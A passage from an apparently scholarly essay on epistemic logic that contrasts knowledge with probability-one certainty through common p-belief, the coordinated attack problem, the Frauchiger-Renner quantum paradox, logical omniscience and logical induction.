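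Brandenburger and Dekel therefore add to each person's information every event to which she gives probability zero at all worlds. Ruth gives {e} probability zero at all worlds, so her cells become {h, t} and {e}, like Tom's. A claim is then common certainty at w exactly when some event contains w, belongs to both people's enlarged information, and includes only worlds where both are certain of the claim. For example, "heads or tails" is common certainty at h because {h, t} is such an event.

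They also need each person to have probabilities in cells with prior probability zero, where dividing by the prior probability is impossible. These probabilities must be *proper*, which means that a person always gives probability one to the information she actually has. The enlargement treats a possibility Ruth neglects as one she can exclude, but it doesn't enable her to see edges. The difference between neglecting a possibility and excluding it was the gap between certainty and knowledge in the original coin example.

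### Nearly common knowledge

In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), Dov Monderer and Dov Samet go further and replace probability one with any probability p. An event F is an evident p-belief if everyone gives F a probability of at least p whenever F occurs. A claim is common p-belief at w if w belongs to an evident p-belief F and everyone gives the claim a probability of at least p throughout F.

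In the four-world example, let F = {1, 2}. At both worlds in F, Ruth gives F probability one and Tom gives it 2/3, and both are certain that Ruth's probability for E is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3. These two probabilities are therefore common 2/3-belief at world 1.

Monderer and Samet prove that if people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − p). The proof slightly extends Aumann's argument. Let G be the union of Ruth's cells that overlap F. Her probability for E is q in each of these cells, so the probability of E given G is q. F makes up at least a fraction p of G's probability, so the probability of E given F differs from q by at most 1 − p. Tom's probability for E is also within 1 − p of the probability of E given F, so his and Ruth's differ by at most 2(1 − p).

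| Degree of common belief, p | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 |

The bound for p = 2/3 is loose, since Ruth's and Tom's probabilities differ by only 1/6. The last row matters most for comparing knowledge with certainty. If F has positive prior probability, common *certainty* of one another's probabilities is enough to make people agree, even without common knowledge.

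### Two generals and a messenger

Acting together can be more demanding than agreeing. In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from Jim Gray, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn". The message arrives, but A does not know that, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A would have to acknowledge it in turn, and so on.

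No number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. With no messages, the plan fails because B has not heard of the attack. Suppose instead that some plan works with k + 1 delivered messages and none works with fewer. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

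Halpern and Moses explain this through common knowledge. If a plan guarantees that the generals attack together, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires every level. Halpern and Moses prove in general that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed.

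Now suppose the messenger gets through with probability 0.99. A sends one message and attacks regardless, and B attacks if he receives it. If the message arrives, B is certain that both will attack, and A assigns probability 0.99 to both attacking. Fagin and Halpern's probabilistic common knowledge, as Perry summarizes it, requires everyone to know that her own probability for φ is at least b, then that her probability for "φ, and everyone meets the first condition" is at least b, and so on. The claim that both generals will attack meets this definition with b = 0.99 as soon as the message arrives.

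If A sends three messengers whose risks of not arriving are independent, b rises to 0.999999. An acknowledgement does not raise b. Suppose A waits for one before attacking. Once it arrives, he is certain that B will attack, but B assigns only a 0.99 probability to its having arrived.

Suppose general A considers it possible that the enemy will capture the messenger but gives this probability zero. When the single message arrives, the joint attack is common certainty. If the enemy captures the messenger, A is just as certain that both generals will attack, and so attacks alone. Whether the rule "attack only if you are sure" ever lets the generals attack therefore depends on whether "sure" means knowledge or probability-one certainty.

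### Four physicists

A thought experiment that Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published in 2018 also concerns certainty about other people's certainty. It extends one by Eugene Wigner, in which a friend measures a quantum system inside a closed laboratory and sees one definite result. Wigner, who is outside, may treat the whole laboratory as a quantum system, and his description of it contains no definite result.

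Boge (2019), in *Quantum information vs. epistemic logic*, calls the four agents Amanda, Gustavo, Chris and David. Amanda makes a measurement that yields 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If she gets 0, she sends Gustavo a particle that will yield 0 when he measures it. If she gets 1, she sends one that is equally likely to yield 0 or 1. Chris then measures Amanda's whole laboratory, including her memory, and David does the same to Gustavo's. Each of these measurements yields "ok" or "fail".

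Quantum theory gives every combination of results an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of that combination. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) for Amanda and Gustavo each have amplitude 1/√3. To get the amplitude for "ok", we subtract the amplitude for 1 in the measured laboratory from the amplitude for 0, and divide by √2.

| Combination | Amplitude | Probability |
|---|---|---|
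| Amanda 0, Gustavo 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gustavo 0, Chris "ok" | (1/√3 − 1/√3)/√2 = 0 | 0 |
| Amanda 1, David "ok" | (1/√3 − 1/√3)/√2 = 0 | 0 |
| Chris "ok", David "ok" | (1/√3 − 0 − 1/√3 + 1/√3)/2 = 1/(2√3) | 1/12 |

In one run in twelve, Chris and David both get "ok". Chris can then infer from the second row that Gustavo got 1. Gustavo can infer from the first row that Amanda got 1. Amanda, having got 1, is certain from the third row that David will get "fail". Chris passes his result on to David. If Gustavo adopts Amanda's certainty, Chris adopts Gustavo's, and David adopts Chris's, then David is certain that he will get "fail", but he gets "ok".

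Frauchiger and Renner state three rules. Rule Q lets an agent be certain of whatever quantum theory gives probability one. Rule S forbids her to be certain both that a measurement has a certain result and that it does not. Rule C is the step from one agent to another, and as *Understanding the Frauchiger-Renner Argument* (2020) stresses, it covers only agents who reason by the same rules. In our notation, with a subscript for each agent, it is:

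> Cert_A Cert_B φ → Cert_A φ

If A knows that B knows φ, then A knows φ. This follows from axiom T, because at every world accessible to A, B knows φ and so φ is true. The same inference can fail for certainty. An illegitimate woman, for example, may be certain that an acquaintance is certain she is legitimate without being certain of it herself. Boge proves that the inference, called rule C, holds in every model that satisfies T, and gives a similar counterexample for KD45. He concludes that although Frauchiger and Renner speak of certainty, their argument needs knowledge.

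This removes the contradiction but does not explain what went wrong. An agent whose certainties obey KD45 can be mistaken only at worlds to which she gives probability zero. If Chris's and Gustavo's inferences are sound, Amanda is mistaken in a twelfth of all runs. Anyone who calculates with the whole set-up gives her mistake a positive probability, so her own probability of one is hard to defend.

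Boge also offers a stronger theorem that does without rule C and requires only axiom D, so reading the argument in terms of certainty would not avoid the contradiction. Since "both ok" has probability 1/12, David can't be certain that it will not happen. At every world, he therefore considers possible some world where it does. At such a world, Amanda is certain that David gets "fail", so there is a world v where he does. At v, David has seen "fail" and is certain that he did not get "ok", which contradicts his still having to consider a "both ok" world possible.

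The theorem's weak point is that it uses a single Cert for David before and after his measurement. Someone who measures a fair quantum coin is not certain of heads beforehand but may be certain of it afterwards, so Boge's conditions would make her contradict herself even with no other agent involved. The theorem therefore does not rule out the solution that the failure of rule C allows.

Others blame the logic itself. Nurgalieva and del Rio (2018), in *Inadequacy of Modal Logic in Quantum Settings*, found that the original proof needs a further assumption, that agents may describe each other's laboratories as evolving without collapse to a definite result. They also proposed that one agent should adopt another's knowledge only when she has grounds to trust it. Baltag and Smets (2023), in *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)*, find this unhelpful. They argue that passing on knowledge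 follows from the standard axioms, which work for practically every multi-agent protocol, and that analyses of this kind offer no replacement for those axioms. But they derive the principle from T, which does not hold in general when "knows" means giving probability one, as they explain it here.

Denying rule C to the agents inside the laboratories may not be enough. *A refined Frauchiger--Renner paradox based on strong contextuality* (2024) describes a version in which only three outside observers reason and have to trust one another's statements. Boge suspects the assumption that Nurgalieva and del Rio identified. Drawing on Richard Healey, he notes that Amanda may predict David's result from the particle she sent only if its links with other systems do not matter. Those links do matter, because Chris measures Amanda's laboratory in the meantime.

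Baltag and Smets propose a test for whether one agent may treat another as an observer. As far as she can know, it must remain possible that the other's information will never be completely erased from the universe. Wigner's measurement of the laboratory erases the friend's record, so the friend fails the test. If the friend might have leaked the result to somebody outside, Wigner's and the friend's descriptions become compatible.

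In their example, Wigner gives a leak probability 0.01. His description of the laboratory then becomes a mixture of possible states, in which the state that matches the friend's result has weight 1/200. A later report can raise this weight to one. If Wigner instead considered a leak possible but gave it probability zero, his description would not change, and it would still be incompatible with the friend's.

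## Can these models describe reasoners who miss consequences?

Every agent so far, from the woman with the water tank to the four physicists, knows everything that follows from what she knows. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and both of our definitions require it. A logical truth holds at every world, so it holds at every accessible world and has probability one. The agent therefore knows it and is certain of it. Both notions also obey axiom K, so she knows whatever follows from what she knows, and is certain of whatever follows from what she is certain of. We can remove axioms T, 4 and 5 by changing the accessibility relation, but Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that no such change removes omniscience.

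Probability adds the constraint that if φ implies ψ, then ψ must be at least as probable as φ, even when neither is certain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She cannot give the claim probability 1/10, though that seems right for someone who has not calculated the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues also recall being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) when Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about the gaps between primes. If every world has the same arithmetic, an agent in our models already gives the conjecture probability one or zero, so no such result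 can change that probability.

### A number that is almost certainly prime

Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle discussed a case in which this causes trouble. Alice wants to know whether a very large number n is prime. Michael Rabin's test picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it and n. A prime n always passes, but if n is composite, at least three-quarters of the possible picks expose it. A composite n therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and ten independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰, or 1/1,048,576. People say that a number that has passed ten rounds is almost certainly prime.

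The model cannot describe a reasoner who misses consequences. Suppose Alice uses a randomized test to check whether n is prime. Worlds can differ in which numbers the test picked, but n is prime at all of them or at none. "n is prime" therefore has probability one or zero, and Alice knows which before she runs the test.

The figure of less than one in a million is the probability that all ten picks fail to expose n, *if n is composite*. So for any n, the test gives the right answer with probability greater than 0.999999. To get from there to the probability that n is prime, we need to know how likely n was to be prime beforehand, and so we need worlds with different numbers in them. Suppose that a computer draws a number at random, tests it and reports the result without showing Alice the number. Bayes' rule then gives:

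| Share of primes among the numbers it might draw | Highest possible probability that a number is composite, given that it passed |
|---|---|
| one in 2 | about one in a million |
| one in 1,150 (odd numbers with 1,000 digits) | about one in 900 |
| one in a billion | about 99.9 per cent |

These are worst cases, because most large composite numbers fail far more often than the guarantee requires.

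If Alice now reads the number off the screen, only worlds with that number remain accessible, and by the definition of K she knows whether it is prime. Halpern and Pucella notice this problem and describe the test result as *evidence* instead. The weight that passing lends to "n is prime" is:

> pr(passes if prime) / (pr(passes if prime) + pr(passes if composite))

With ten rounds, the weight is at least 1/(1 + 1/1,048,576), which exceeds 0.999999. (Halpern and Pucella use a weaker guarantee of 1/2 per round, which gives a weight of at least 2/3 after one round.) The weight does not depend on how common primes are, and it equals the probability that n is prime only if n was equally likely to be prime or composite beforehand. But to apply the formula to a number that Alice can see, her model still needs one world where n is prime and another where it is composite, and one of these worlds is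 impossible.

### Four ways to miss a consequence

Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of changing the clause for knowledge.

- The *syntactic* approach lists the formulas the agent knows at each world. She knows φ if φ is on the list.
- The *awareness* approach adds a condition to the usual clause. She knows φ if it is true at every accessible world and she is aware of φ.
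- *Algorithmic knowledge* gives her a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?". She knows φ if the procedure answers "Yes" when she asks about φ.
- The *impossible-worlds* approach keeps the usual clause but lets her consider worlds where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. The modeller chooses which formulas are true at such a world, so both φ and ¬φ may be true there, or neither.

Without probability, the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of formulas, however incoherent, and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the facts are as described and the agent knows exactly the formulas in the set. In the syntactic approach, we list the formulas, and in the algorithmic approach, we write a procedure that answers "Yes" to exactly those formulas. In the impossible-worlds approach, we make a single impossible world accessible and let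 exactly those formulas be true there. In the awareness approach, we make no world accessible, so every formula is trivially true at all accessible worlds and the agent knows exactly the formulas she is aware of.

The awareness model no longer works once we add probability. The probabilities of the accessible worlds must sum to one, so at least one world must be accessible. Every formula the agent knows is true at that world, so she can't know both φ and ¬φ.

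Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ more deeply in how they treat probability. Awareness restricts what a reasoner knows, but the probability of φ is still the total probability of the worlds where φ is true. Equivalent formulas therefore have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ sum to one, whether or not she is aware of either. With impossible worlds, both laws can fail. If φ and ¬φ are both true at an impossible world with positive probability, their probabilities can sum to more than one. If neither is true there, the sum can be less than one. Halpern and Pucella show that the only remaining law for the probability of a single formula is that it lies between zero and one.

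The changes also affect the links between knowledge and certainty. If the agent gives positive probability to all and only the accessible worlds, then under the standard clauses she knows exactly what she is certain of.

| Approach | Is she certain of everything she knows? | Does she know everything she is certain of? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes |
| Syntactic | not necessarily | not necessarily |
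| Awareness | yes | not necessarily |
| Algorithmic knowledge | if the procedure answers "Yes" only to what is true at every accessible world | not necessarily |
| Impossible worlds | yes | yes |

If n is prime, Alice's awareness model may contain just one world. She is then certain that n is prime, but she does not know it if she is unaware of the claim. Certainty and knowledge can therefore differ even without null worlds. But it is odd to call her certain of a claim she has never considered. Halpern and Pucella think the awareness approach is reasonable when probabilities are objective, since equivalent claims have equal objective chances, but unsuitable when probabilities represent the agent's own view.

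The only axiom Halpern and Pucella give to link knowledge and probability is that whatever the agent knows has positive probability. Their models support the full entailment axiom, that whatever she knows has probability one, because a formula true at every accessible world has probability one. The weaker axiom alone would allow her to know φ while giving it probability 1/2, which cannot happen in any of their models.

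Ten rounds of Rabin's test can also serve as Alice's procedure for algorithmic knowledge. If a number is composite, she would then "know" that it is prime in at most about one run in a million. Halpern and Pucella's 2005 paper handles the randomness by including the outcomes of the procedure's coin tosses in the description of each world, so that the procedure gives a definite answer there. Algorithmic knowledge suits cases where we know what method the agent uses, such as that of an eavesdropper who can decrypt a message only with the right key.

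Impossible worlds seem to me the best way to model Alice. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to a world where n is prime and 1/2 to one where it is composite. After ten successful rounds, her probability that n is composite is at most about one in a million, so "almost certainly prime" now describes her opinion of this particular number. She still doesn't know that n is prime, because the composite world remains accessible, and she isn't certain of it, because that world has positive probability.

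The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. If Alice understands multiplication, a world where 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 is prime should strike her as absurd. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a description that leaves out details such as how multiplication works. If Alice cares about k numbers, we begin with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each way of labelling them prime or composite. We then use a simple check to remove the worlds she can easily see are impossible. The check might show that 3 is prime but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As she calculates more, we make the check stronger and remove more worlds.

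### Probabilities for unproved claims

The impossible-worlds approach allows Alice to give "n is prime" probability 1/2, but it also allows her to give probability 0.9 to both that claim and its negation. We still need an account of which probabilities are reasonable for someone who has not finished calculating.

Applying the usual laws of probability to the whole of arithmetic does not give a model of a reasoner who misses consequences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a common additional rule, the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. They prove that any probability function that obeys this rule and gives probability one to the theorems of arithmetic also gives probability one to every arithmetical truth and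 zero to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formula defines these probabilities either, and no computer can calculate them.

Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirements so that a claim must have probability one if it is *provable*, and probabilities must add up for claims that *provably* exclude each other. Some functions that meet these conditions are computable in the limit, which means a program can output a series of guesses that converges on the right value. But nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is, and Mercier and colleagues consider such a function no more useful to finite beings than one they cannot define at all.

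*Logical Induction* (2016) instead gives the reasoner a probability for every sentence on every day and sets a standard for how these should change. The theory treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs. A trader is a program that runs in a reasonable time and decides what to buy and sell at each day's prices. It exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit her. A 2017 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues gives a shorter account of the same theory.

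Logical induction relaxes de Finetti's betting standard, under which a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

Suppose the reasoner charges 20 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" for every n. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s, so a trader who keeps selling shares receives 20 cents for each and pays out 10 on average. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. Similarly, if a program can quickly generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if the prover doesn't reach its proof until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking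 enough of them.

The price of each sentence converges, and the limits obey the ordinary laws of probability. A sentence's limit is one if and only if the sentence is provable. If we count a mathematical claim as known when the prover can prove it, certainty and knowledge coincide in the limit. They may differ on any given day, because the standard constrains prices only in the long run, and a sentence the prover has already proved might still have a price of 60 cents. A true sentence that the prover can neither prove nor disprove has a limit strictly between zero and one, whereas the Gaifman condition would give it probability one.

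*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why undecidable sentences keep a price at all. If shares paid out only on a proof, prices would reflect provability, and shares in an undecidable sentence or its negation would never pay. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs so far. Each assignment makes either the sentence or its negation true, so one share of each is worth a dollar in total.

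Logical inductors can also handle sentences that refer to their own probabilities. We saw in the discussion of probability one that such sentences make exact introspection inconsistent. For each day n, consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. As n grows, the day-n price of the nth sentence approaches 50 cents. This causes no contradiction because the reasoner knows her own prices only approximately.

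Miller's principle needs a similar adjustment. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its price on some later day is below 50 cents. Its probability given that the later price is above 50 cents should be near zero, because the sentence is then false. But Miller's principle would put that probability above 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the principle in which the reasoner can refer to her later prices only with limited precision.

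Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests applying logical induction to programs that can read each other's source code. Before such a program has proved what another will do, it could use the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the other program cooperates".

The theory's main weakness is that its guarantees concern the limit. The limiting prices meet the weakened conditions of Mercier and colleagues and are computable only in the limit, so the same complaint applies. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds and doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) addresses decisions. It requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis about earning high rewards, each infinitely often, and to follow those whose promised rewards materialise. Agents with limited computing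 power can meet this standard without being logically omniscient, but they can still choose badly for an arbitrarily long finite time.
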